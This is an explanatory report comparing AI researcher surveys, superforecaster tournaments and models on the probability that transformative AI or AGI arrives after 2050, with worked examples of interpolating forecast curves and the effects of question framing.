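# The probability that transformative AI arrives after 2050: surveys, forecasting platforms and models compared

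## What does it mean to put probability after 2050?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a high threshold of ability or of effect on the world. AI researchers have answered surveys on the subject since at least 2009, people with good forecasting records on other matters have entered predictions in tournaments and on websites, and a handful of analysts have built mathematical models. Most of these forecasts are reported as a single year, usually the median, which is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

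A median of 2040 leaves half the probability for later years, but it doesn't show how that half is divided among the 2040s, the rest of the century, later centuries and the chance that transformative AI never arrives. The probability beyond 2050 therefore can't be calculated from the median alone. Published forecasts put it anywhere from a few percent to more than 90 percent.

### Four events with similar names

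Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Holden Karnofsky set out the term for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He also gave a more concrete test, which any one of three developments would meet. The first is AI that can do, without human help, all the scientific work behind a technology that brings on a transition of that size. The second is AI that can do the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs in 2016, or for more than half of world wages, at about the cost of employing people. The third is an AI-based technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drives the transition.

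Readers tended to picture transformative AI as too small a change. Luke Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* (2019) charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. He adds that the full impact of transformative AI doesn't have to appear by the forecast date, as long as it is more or less locked in by then. Other forecasters prefer a threshold that statisticians could check. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, counted any scenario in which world output in one year exceeds 115 percent of its highest level in any earlier year as transformative AI.

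Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, but each forecaster sets a different test for it. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) requires programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labor.

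High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) come from a series of surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, which surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work that requires being human, such as jury service. Both also concern feasibility, not adoption, so a machine that could be built counts even if no employer would buy it. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption when forecasting HLMI, but not when forecasting FAOL. The HLMI forecasts therefore exclude the possibility of a war that halts research for decades, while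 the FAOL forecasts can account for it.

These are different events, so a probability for one can't be used as a probability for another. Karnofsky expected TAI to be the easiest to meet, since AI might transform the world through a few domains while lacking many human abilities. Defining TAI by a growth threshold can reverse that order, because capable machines might exist for years before world output jumps. Even HLMI and FAOL, which seem similar, have medians 69 years apart in the 2023 survey.

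The thresholds are also vague. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers enter without being able to say at which step. For a question about 2050, the vagueness matters only if AI crosses the thresholds within a few years of that date.

### From a curve to one number

A full forecast gives the probability F(t) that the event has happened by the end of each year t. This function, called the cumulative distribution, never falls, and it levels off at the probability that the event ever happens, which may be less than 1. A quantile is the year in which F reaches a given probability. For example, F reaches 0.10 in the 10 percent quantile year and 0.50 in the median year. The probability beyond 2050 is 1 − F(2050).

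Suppose two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, both give 2040 as their median.

| Probability that the event has happened by the end of | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 5% | 20% |
| 2035 | 22% | 37% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2050 | 85% | 60% |
| 2100 | 99% | 82% |
| ever | 99% | 90% |

Ana gives a 15 percent probability that transformative AI arrives after 2050, and Ben gives 40 percent. Ana might think the remaining obstacles are of a known size and will take about fifteen years to overcome. Ben might think current methods will either succeed soon or stall. Ben also gives the higher probability of arrival by 2030, so calling his timeline "long" and hers "short" would be wrong.

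The difference affects how much to invest in work that is useful only if transformative AI arrives late, such as building a research field that needs decades to mature. All else equal, such work is worth nearly three times as much on Ben's figures as on Ana's.

Real forecasts have this shape too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and is one of the best-known advocates of early dates, had a median of 2030 when Ord wrote, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His 80 percent interval, from the 10 percent quantile to the 90 percent quantile, began in 2027 and ended after 2050, so he put more than 10 percent of his probability after 2050. Ord also divided the same curve by US presidential term, and 24 percent of it fell after the term that ends in January 2037. Kokotajlo's probability for after 2050 was therefore between 10 and 24 percent,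 a substantial share that most people would have left out by repeating his forecast as "2030".

### Late, very late and never

Ben's 40 percent divides into 22 points for arrival between 2050 and 2100 (82 − 60), 8 points for arrival after 2100 (90 − 82) and 10 points for never (100 − 90). In symbols, with F(∞) for the level at which the curve flattens out:

1 − F(2050) = [F(2100) − F(2050)] + [F(∞) − F(2100)] + [1 − F(∞)]

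Few forecasters publish enough figures for all three subtractions. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by certain years. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster (a person with an accurate record on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions) gave 20.5 percent for 2050 and 74.8 percent for 2100. Subtraction leaves 54.3 percentage points for the second half of the century and 25.2 for "later or never", which the answers don't separate. The 54.3 figure is approximate, because the median forecaster for 2050 may not be the median forecaster for 2100.

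Most of the superforecasters' late probability thus fell within this century, while most of the late probability in Davidson's model falls after 2100. His central estimate for AGI by 2100 was 20 percent, which leaves 80 percent for later or never. He is unusual in giving "never" a number: he started with a 10 percent weight on AGI being impossible. That weight then rises somewhat, because seven decades without AGI are to be expected if AGI is impossible and slightly surprising if it is possible. Even so, most of his 80 percent is for arrival after 2100. AGI might also never arrive because people lose the means to build it or decide not to.

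Some respondents to the researcher survey wrote "never" or "infinity" when asked for a number of years. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the survey paper, entered such answers as 100,000,000 years and found that the choice of number made no difference to the analysis. They then fitted a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, to each person's three answers. Every gamma curve eventually approaches 1, so the fitted forecasts include extremely late dates but give no probability to "never". This has little effect on the probability for 2050, because 100 million years and "never" both count as after 2050. But readers can't get the researchers' probability of "never" from the published curve.

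### Dates that assume arrival

Some forecasters give dates only on the assumption that the event happens. Their curve, call it G, is conditional: it reaches 1 by construction. To recover the unconditional curve a reader has to multiply by p, the probability that the event happens at all:

F(2050) = p × G(2050)

The best real example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel estimated how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, and when that would happen if it does. The median expert put the probability at 80 percent. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

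The probability of arrival by 2050 is 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, which leaves 60 percent beyond 2050, although a reader who sees only "median 2050" will assume 50 percent. That 60 percent consists of 40 points for 2050 to 2100 and 20 points for later or never. The unconditional median is about 2057, because F reaches 0.50 only where G reaches 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625, halfway between the conditional quantiles for 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying the medians of two separate answers. Multiplying each expert's own pair of answers first and then taking the median could give a somewhat different result.

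The HLMI question also has a condition of this type, which is that science continues undisturbed. The published forecast does not include a probability that this condition holds, so we cannot correct for it. If a major disruption would delay HLMI, as seems likely, the survey's curve understates the probability after 2050 by an unknown amount.

### Finding a figure for 2050

When a forecaster gives a figure for 2050, it is the best evidence and takes precedence over any figure a reader could calculate. Even that figure is slightly ambiguous, because many people write "by 2050" without saying whether 2050 itself counts. Tables in this field are loose enough about this that a difference of two or three percentage points deserves little weight.

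Where a forecaster published only quantiles, we interpolate between the nearest two and label the result "derived". For example, if a forecast has a median of 2045 and a 75 percent quantile of 2060, F(2050) must lie between 50 and 75 percent, so the probability beyond 2050 is between 25 and 50 percent whatever the shape of the curve. Linear interpolation gives 42 percent. That is probably a little high, because most forecast curves rise steeply and then flatten, and a straight line between two points on the flattening part runs below the curve.

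Epoch AI, a research group, did much the same in a review of forecasts made up to early 2023. It compared the probabilities that ten of them gave for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and italicized the values it had interpolated with a gamma curve. Karnofsky's forecast gives an idea of the error involved. He had put the probability of TAI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted its curve to the 2060 and 2100 figures alone and got 44 percent by 2050, which leaves 56 percent after 2050. A straight line from 10 percent in 2036 to 50 percent in 2060 gives 33 percent by 2050, which leaves 67 percent.

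The fitted curve also put 24 percent on arrival by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with his estimate of "more than 10 percent" for 2036. Epoch AI warned that the fit would miss important parts of his view. The straight line is also flawed because it treats "more than 10" as 10. An uncertainty of about ten percentage points seems fair for a derived figure when the quantiles on either side are decades apart.

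Early quantiles are of little use for estimating the probability after 2050. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of forecasters by the year by which each gives AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving. For the 2022 superforecasters that year was in the late 2040s, which implies only that they put at most 75 percent after 2050.

A median year alone shows only whether the probability of arrival after 2050 is above or below 50 percent. Ord cites the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Erdil's probability for after 2050 is therefore below 50 percent, but it could be 45 percent or 5 percent. Even this inference fails if the median is conditional. The superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a median year of 2047 for AGI, assuming that it arrives before 2100, and they assigned 80 percent to that assumption.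 Their unconditional probability of AGI by 2047 was therefore only 40 percent, and unless it rises very fast over the next three years, more than half of their probability lies after 2050.

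## What do surveys of AI researchers say?

In October 2023, AI researchers collectively gave a little under a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive after 2050. This estimate is based on the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts reported a probability curve and the years at which it reaches certain probabilities, so the figure for 2050 has to be interpolated. Changing only the form of the question shifts that figure by about 20 percentage points.

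*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an earlier survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving by some year between 2040 and 2050 and a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2075.

### Who answered

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues identified about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one or more of six leading AI venues (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the Journal of Machine Learning Research). They had working email addresses for 18,459 of them, and 2,778 (15 percent) responded. The 2022 round went to a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and 738 (17 percent) responded. Each participant saw a random selection of the questions, so the 2023 forecast of HLMI is based on 1,714 answers.

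A 15 percent response rate is ordinary for such a large mailing, but it could still distort the forecast if people who expected early or late dates were more likely to respond. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic in its invitations only as the future of AI progress. It also paid participants $50, after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate. It later used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee. This probably didn't distort the forecast much, because neither citation counts nor years in the field had a significant effect on HLMI forecasts.

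Researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, but they were only 84 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee. They gave 624 of the 1,609 forecasts from people of known region, or 39 percent, compared with about 46 percent in a fully representative sample. Correcting for this difference would bring the median forward by less than a year (seven percentage points times 11 years).

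Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so people with a special interest in the subject can't have driven the result. For the same reason, most of the forecasts were probably quick guesses, made partway through a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes.

### Three rounds

| Round | Answers on HLMI | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | Probability beyond 2050 (derived) |
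| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 259 | 2025 | 2061 | 50–62% |
| 2022 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 | 50–63% |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 44–49% |

The first four columns are from the final journal version of Grace and colleagues' paper. The 2016 count is from before data cleaning. AI Impacts originally gave the 2022 median as 2059, and Grace and colleagues attribute the difference to small changes in code and cleaning. The medians for 2016 and 2022 are later than 2050, so at least half of the probability falls after that year. The upper limit on that probability comes from a straight line between the 10 percent and 50 percent years.

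*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) puts the published 2023 curve at 20 percent in 2031, 50 percent in 2047 and 80 percent in 2110. If the curve flattens steadily after 2031, as forecast curves usually do, it is between 51 and 56 percent in 2050. The lower figure comes from a straight line between the 2047 and 2110 points, and the upper figure from extending the line between the 2031 and 2047 points by three years. This leaves 44 to 49 percent for the years after 2050 or for HLMI never arriving. By the same method, 20 to 25 of those percentage points are for HLMI arriving after 2100 or never.

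The median forecast hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate survey from 2019, which found no significant difference from the 2016 forecast. Among respondents who had also answered in 2016, the combined median moved from 2062 to 2076.

The median HLMI forecast moved 13 years closer between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The addition of four venues to the 2023 survey doesn't explain the change, because researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and those who had not gave medians about three months apart. Grace and colleagues compared the two rounds using only people who had answered the same form of the question. After trimming extreme answers, they found a drop of about 12 years (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 17).

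Forecasts for narrower achievements changed much less. The survey covers dozens of specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, the median date moved one year closer on average, with 21 expected sooner than before and 11 later. Most of these tasks were already forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move, but the contrast suggests that the 13-year shift reflects a change of mood about AI in general more than new estimates of particular abilities.

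AI Impacts also estimated a date indirectly, by asking researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the gap to human-level performance the area had closed in that time. Extending each area's progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 more years, or 2042. That date may be too late, since 60 percent of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. However, HLMI requires machines to be better at every task, and the median area could reach human level long before the last one does. The estimate therefore gives little reason to raise or lower the probability of arrival after 2050.

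### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gave three pairs of a date and a probability. AI Impacts asked a randomly chosen half of the respondents in how many years HLMI would be 10, 50 and 90 percent likely (fixed-probabilities questions). It asked the other half how likely HLMI would be within 10, 20 and 40 years (fixed-years questions).

The gamma curve that Grace and colleagues fitted to each person's answers has the formula

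F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) θ^k)] × ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx

where t is the number of years since the survey and Γ(k) is the constant that makes the curve level off at 1. The curve has two adjustable parameters. The scale θ, measured in years, stretches it along the time axis. The shape k governs the early years. With k = 1, HLMI has the same chance of arriving in each year, given that it hasn't arrived before. With a larger k, that chance starts near zero and grows. For each respondent, the fitting procedure finds the k and θ that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

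Σ [pᵢ − F(tᵢ)]²

Here pᵢ is the probability the respondent gave for a date tᵢ years away, and F(tᵢ) is the height of the curve at that date.

A respondent might think HLMI is 10 percent likely within 5 years, 50 percent likely within 20 and 90 percent likely within 50. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 years fits these answers well, giving 10, 50 and 88 percent. For a respondent to the 2023 survey, 2050 was 27 years away. The curve gives a 63 percent probability of HLMI by then, so the implied probability that it arrives after 2050 is 37 percent.

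The last step is to average the curves of all n respondents, year by year:

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

This mean curve is the aggregate forecast that reaches 50 percent in 2047. It might not resemble any one respondent's view. If half of the respondents were sure HLMI would arrive by 2030 and the other half were sure it would arrive after 2100, the mean curve would stay at 50 percent from 2030 to 2100.

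### The same question in two forms

The respondent in the example gave the median answers to the fixed-probabilities questions, which were 5, 20 and 50 years. Adamczewski tabulated the answers to both forms before any curve-fitting. The middle 70 percent of answers lie between the 15th and 85th percentiles in the table.

| HLMI question, October 2023 | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
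| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years until 10% likely | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until 50% likely | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until 90% likely | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Probability within 10 years (by 2033) | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Probability within 20 years (by 2043) | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Probability within 40 years (by 2063) | 10% | 50% | 95% |

The forms were assigned randomly, so the two groups should have held similar views. But for 2043, the medians correspond to a probability of 50 percent in the fixed-probabilities group and 30 percent in the fixed-years group.

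The gap at 2050 is about as large. For the fixed-probability questions, the median answers rise from 50 percent at 20 years to 90 percent at 50 years. Linear interpolation to 27 years gives 50 + 40 × 7/30 = 59 percent by 2050, leaving 41 percent after it. (The gamma curve left 37 percent because it bends above the straight line.) For the fixed-year questions, the median answers rise from 30 percent at 20 years to 50 percent at 40 years, so the same method gives 30 + 20 × 7/20 = 37 percent by 2050, leaving 63 percent after it.

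In all three rounds, fixed-years questions produced later forecasts than fixed-probabilities questions. In 2023, the mean curve for HLMI reached 50 percent in 2040 for the fixed-probabilities group and in 2057 for the fixed-years group. The difference also appeared in forecasts about automating the job of retail salesperson. The fixed-years group gave a median probability of 50 percent for automation by 2043, while about 85 percent of the fixed-probabilities group gave a 50 percent date of 2043 or earlier.

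The survey doesn't isolate the cause, but someone asked on the fixed-probabilities form to name the year in which HLMI becomes 90 percent likely may assume that such a year exists. Anyone who gave HLMI more than a 10 percent chance of never arriving should have answered "never", and almost nobody did. The mean answer to the 90 percent question was about 457,000 years, which is what four answers of "never" among the group's 875 members would produce if each were counted as 100 million years. The fixed-years form doesn't imply that HLMI will arrive, and at least 15 percent of the people who got it put the chance of HLMI by 2063 at 10 percent or less. The years listed may also have influenced people. A respondent without firm views who sees 10, 20 and 40 years might spread low, middling and higher probabilities across them.

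Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate and give the two equal weight. The fixed-years answers are a better record of what people say about 2050, though not necessarily better forecasts. A person who has given probabilities for 2043 and 2063 has come close to giving one for 2050, whereas the typical fixed-probabilities respondent named only 2043 and 2073, so the probability for 2050 has to come from the fitted curve.

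### Where the gamma curve fails

A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. Adamczewski found that the typical fit was acceptable but more than 15 percent were extremely poor. In the worst cases, the curve passes through two of a respondent's answers and misses the third. In the fixed-probabilities fits he examined, the curve always missed the answer for 10 percent or 90 percent, never the answer for 50 percent.

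This happens because the fitting procedure measures error by squared differences in probability. For example, one respondent gave the event a 90 percent chance of happening within 150 years, while the fitted curve gives 99.98 percent. The squared error is only about 0.01, so the procedure tolerates it if the curve fits more closely elsewhere. But the curve reduces the probability left for dates more than 150 years away from the respondent's 10 percent to 0.02 percent.

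Adamczewski recommends a different measure of error, the log loss:

−Σ [pᵢ log F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − F(tᵢ))]

If a respondent says 90 percent, this quantity grows without limit as the curve approaches 100 percent, so a fitted value of 99.98 percent no longer counts as a small error. He also replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass exactly through all three answers.

Neither change made much difference to the aggregate forecast. Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why, but part of the explanation is that averaging reduces the effect of errors in individual curves. If 15 percent of the curves showed 100 percent where the respondent said 90, the mean curve would be off by 1.5 percentage points. The error at 2050 should be smaller still, because for the typical respondent that year lies between two of their stated answers.

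The later part of the aggregate curve is less reliable. Respondents on the fixed-years form gave no probabilities for years after 2063, so their share of the forecast for 2100 is entirely extrapolated. Most of the survey's fixed-years questions extend to 50 years, but the HLMI question stops at 40 because of a mistake in an earlier round. AI Impacts kept the 40-year limit so that the rounds would stay comparable.

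### Averages and medians

For the late years, the method AI Impacts used to combine the individual curves matters more than the method it used to fit them. If three researchers put the probability of HLMI by 2030 at 40, 5 and 1 percent, the mean is 15 percent and the median is 5 percent. If the same three give 100, 95 and 30 percent for 2100, the mean is 75 percent and the median is 95 percent. The mean is higher than the median in the early years because one person with a short timeline raises it, and lower in the late years because one doubter pulls it down.

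Adamczewski found that the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, both in the HLMI forecasts and in every other forecast for which he compared the two methods. The mean therefore leaves more probability for the distant future. Some of the 20 to 25 percent probability that the published HLMI forecast assigns to HLMI arriving after 2100 comes from a minority of very skeptical respondents, whose answers would have little effect on a median.

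At 2050, the mean and the median give nearly the same result. The fixed-years answers show this without any fitted curves. Their means were 35 percent for 2043 and 55 percent for 2063, which by linear interpolation leaves 58 percent after 2050. The medians leave 63 percent, so they give the later forecast here, by about five percentage points. The published figure of "a little under half" combines two groups of respondents who gave noticeably different answers. If the fixed-years half leaves about 58 percent and the two halves together leave 44 to 49 percent, the fixed-probabilities half must leave somewhere between 30 and 40 percent.

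Adamczewski uses the median in his summary, though he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. His headline curve, which reaches 50% in 2073, also pools the answers on HLMI with those on full automation of labor, so it isn't an alternative estimate for HLMI.

Other ways of combining forecasts work poorly with these data. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities gives a mean of 457,000 years because of a few answers of "never". Some forecasting researchers favor the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. For two people who say 1 percent and 10 percent, the ordinary mean is 5.5 percent and the geometric method gives 3.2 percent. If the first person says 0.1 percent instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05 percent, while the geometric result falls to 1 percent. Adamczewski couldn't apply this method directly because in nearly every year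 some of the fitted curves are practically at 0 or 1, and a single such value determines the result.

He could apply the geometric method after capping the extreme values. For HLMI, the ordinary mean matched the geometric result when he raised every probability below about 10 percent to that level and lowered every probability above about 90 percent to that level. Averaging therefore amounts to treating anyone who is more than 90 percent sure, either way, as only about 90 percent sure. That is a severe discount when half of the respondents had to name the year in which they would be 90 percent sure, but some discount still seems reasonable for such quick judgments.

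### How widely researchers disagree

The 15th and 85th percentile answers give a rough idea of how much individual opinion about 2050 varies. On the fixed-years form, a respondent at the skeptical end gave HLMI a 4 percent chance by 2043 and 10 percent by 2063, which leaves about 94 percent beyond 2050. A respondent at the other end gave 75 and 95 percent, which leaves about 18 percent. On the fixed-probabilities form, a respondent at the early end gave HLMI a 90 percent chance by 2038, which leaves less than 10 percent beyond 2050, while the late end leaves about 81 percent. These figures are approximate, because the answers at a given percentile may come from different people on different questions. They also exclude the 30 percent of answers that were more extreme.

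The published graph can make researchers seem to agree more than they do, because a narrow band surrounds the aggregate curve. The band is a 95 percent confidence interval for the mean. It shows how much the mean might have differed if AI Impacts had surveyed other researchers from the same population, which isn't much with 1,714 answers. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95 percent of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph. The confidence band narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because the sample grew, not because researchers had come to agree.

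Researchers' forecasts for HLMI are spread over a wide range. When Adamczewski plotted the individual probabilities for a series of years, he found no year in which researchers were strongly divided into one camp near 0 percent and another near 100 percent. Respondents seem only partly aware of how far apart they are. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and 44 percent said "not much".

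The researchers' answers vary so widely that many of them will be badly wrong. Grace and colleagues treat this disagreement, and the effect of how questions are framed, as signs that AI researchers are not accurate forecasters of such events. They add that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, as it has been in other fields. Averaging works best when the errors are independent and cancel out. It does not remove an error that most researchers share, such as underestimating how fast the field will move, even if many people answer.

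### Newer surveys

A fourth round took place in 2024. On October 31, 2025, Grace (2025) described its results as "coming soon" in *FAQ*, an explanation of the survey's methods. In April 2026 the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still took its survey median for HLMI, 2047, from the 2023 round. The 44 to 49 percent derived above therefore rests on answers that are three years old, from a population whose median had just moved by 13 years in little more than a year.

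In a more recent survey, which made news in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Their answers concern how fast AI should advance, so they can't be converted into a probability that HLMI arrives after 2050. Someone might want a slowdown precisely because they expect HLMI within a few years.

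## What do superforecasters and expert panels say?

In 2022, the median superforecaster gave about an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive after 2050 or never, while a small group of experts gave about 55 percent. By the spring of 2026, a larger panel of experts gave about 60 percent, and superforecasters gave slightly less. The Forecasting Research Institute collected all of these forecasts by recruiting a few hundred people, asking them to write down their reasons and offering rewards for accuracy, whereas the surveys of AI researchers relied mostly on quick guesses from very large groups.

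### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts, made forecasts about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. According to Hadshar, they worked in teams through four stages, revising their forecasts and their written explanations. The institute gave prizes for good explanations, hoping that persuasive arguments would make other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants could not change their forecasts after October 31, 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

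Nobody will know for decades whether a forecast about 2050 was right, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and guessed what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those whose guesses came closest got the highest scores. This rewards people for understanding how others see a question, and those people may or may not be more accurate about 2050.

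Superforecasters scored better than experts, but only because they were better at predicting what other superforecasters would say. The two groups were about equally good at predicting what experts would say. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have already known their friends' views. Their higher score may therefore not be a reason to trust their later dates.

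Few participants answered the questions on when AGI would arrive. Between 27 and 32 superforecasters answered the main one, depending on the year in question, as did 12 to 15 experts, only five of whom specialized in AI. But more than 80 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts answered the tournament's questions about catastrophes caused by AI. The median of five answers is one person's opinion, and the median of 12 to 15 could easily have moved by ten points if two or three other people had replied.

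### Waiting for Nick Bostrom

AGI has no agreed test, so the institute chose Nick Bostrom as the judge. The main question was how likely he was to affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100. These are the medians Hadshar reports, with the remainder for 2050 (100% minus the median) added.

| Group (number answering) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Beyond 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
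| Superforecasters (27–32) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| All experts (12–15) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 54.5% |
| AI experts only (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% | 54% |

The superforecasters and the experts were 25 points apart on 2050 but only about 10 points apart on 2100. Most of their disagreement was about the two decades before 2050. This is easier to see from the probability that the event happens between years a and b, given that it hasn't happened by year a:

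[F(b) − F(a)] / [1 − F(a)]

For 2030 to 2050, this comes to 20 percent for the superforecasters and 44 percent for the experts. For 2050 to 2100 it is 68 and 72 percent. If Bostrom had still not affirmed AGI by 2050, the two groups would have expected much the same from the following fifty years. Put as a yearly chance, the superforecasters' figures rise from about 1.1 percent before 2050 to 2.3 percent after it, while the experts' stay between 2.5 and 2.9 percent throughout. (All of this treats the medians for different years as if they came from one person.)

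The question measures Bostrom's opinion as well as the state of AI. One team included "Nick Bostrom Convincing" as a separate item in its list of possible obstacles to AGI. If he is slow to be convinced, or defines AGI more strictly than most people, the figures overstate the probability that AGI arrives after 2050. They could also understate it if he announces AGI while others would still object.

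The superforecasters who answered may not have been typical either. In a follow-up survey that defined AGI differently, 78 superforecasters gave a median probability of only 13 percent that it would arrive by 2070.

### Four tests for "advanced AI"

The tournament had a second question on timing, which didn't depend on anyone's opinion of AGI. It asked when developers would train, test and make public a single AI system that could do all of the following:

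- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which the judges try hard to expose it as a machine;
- answer questions well across many fields of expertise;
- solve programming problems of the difficulty used in job interviews, taken from a benchmark called APPS;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

Participants gave a median year and a 90 percent range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The 32 to 34 superforecasters who answered had a median of 2060 and a range of 2035 to 2120. The 23 or 24 experts had a median of 2046 and a range of 2029 to 2097. The nine AI experts among them had the same median and nearly the same range.

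If these curves flatten steadily after reaching 5 percent, the superforecasters' answers imply a probability of 58 to 68 percent for the years after 2050, and the experts' answers imply 39 to 46 percent. These ranges reflect only the uncertainty from interpolation. If the superforecasters' curve starts slowly and steepens before 2060, their probability would be higher than 68 percent.

Both groups therefore left between 8 and 22 points less probability after 2050 for the four tests than for Bostrom's affirmation. The gap may arise because the tests are easier to meet than AGI, because the questions took different forms, or both. One team thought the tests were easier, and expected a system that passes them earlier than it would have expected AGI as the forecasting website Metaculus defines it. The question about Bostrom asked for probabilities by given years, whereas the one about the four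 tests asked for the years that matched given probabilities. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, that change of form alone moved the figure for 2050 by about 20 points in the same direction. The tournament didn't vary the form separately, so its results can't show how much of the gap comes from the easier definition.

Forecasters could answer "never" to the date question. One team reported that some members gave "never" as the late end of their range. These members put the long-term chance of human extinction above 5 percent, so they could not be 95 percent sure that the system would ever exist.

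### Why the teams expected late or early arrival

Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments. One team attributed its disagreement to how much history its members considered. Those who extrapolated from the models of the previous year or two expected the four-test system within a decade. Others considered AI's history of about 75 years, which included many optimistic predictions that failed.

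The most common argument for a late date was that AGI needs a breakthrough. Several teams doubted that making existing models larger would be enough, and one called current AI research a dead end for AGI. Another argued more cautiously that earlier machine learning methods had also brought rapid gains before reaching their limits, and that while progress is still fast, nobody can tell from the curve where it will flatten.

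Some teams expected the inputs to AI training to run out. One calculated that if spending on the largest training runs kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the total budget of even the biggest companies. The same team pointed out that most human behavior isn't recorded digitally, so for most problems there would be no data to train on.

A further difficulty with the four-test question was that one system had to pass every test. A developer might build a far more capable system and never try it on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question would then resolve late for reasons that have little to do with AI's abilities.

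Teams also considered events outside AI research that could delay AI: war, legislation, a deliberate slowdown, or attacks on AI systems by governments, protesters and criminals. One team, supporting a forecast of 55 percent by 2030 and 100 percent by 2050, wrote that the forecast was most likely to be wrong if a catastrophe unrelated to AI set humanity back by years or decades. That possibility should have kept the 2050 figure below 100 percent. War could also speed up AI development, since it might lead to an arms race.

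The arguments for early arrival relied heavily on the models of 2022. Language and image models had done better than most people had expected, and DeepMind's Gato had shown that a single system could handle many tasks. Some forecasters accepted the scaling hypothesis, which holds that AGI requires no further theoretical breakthroughs. Others hoped for much cheaper computing from quantum or optical hardware.

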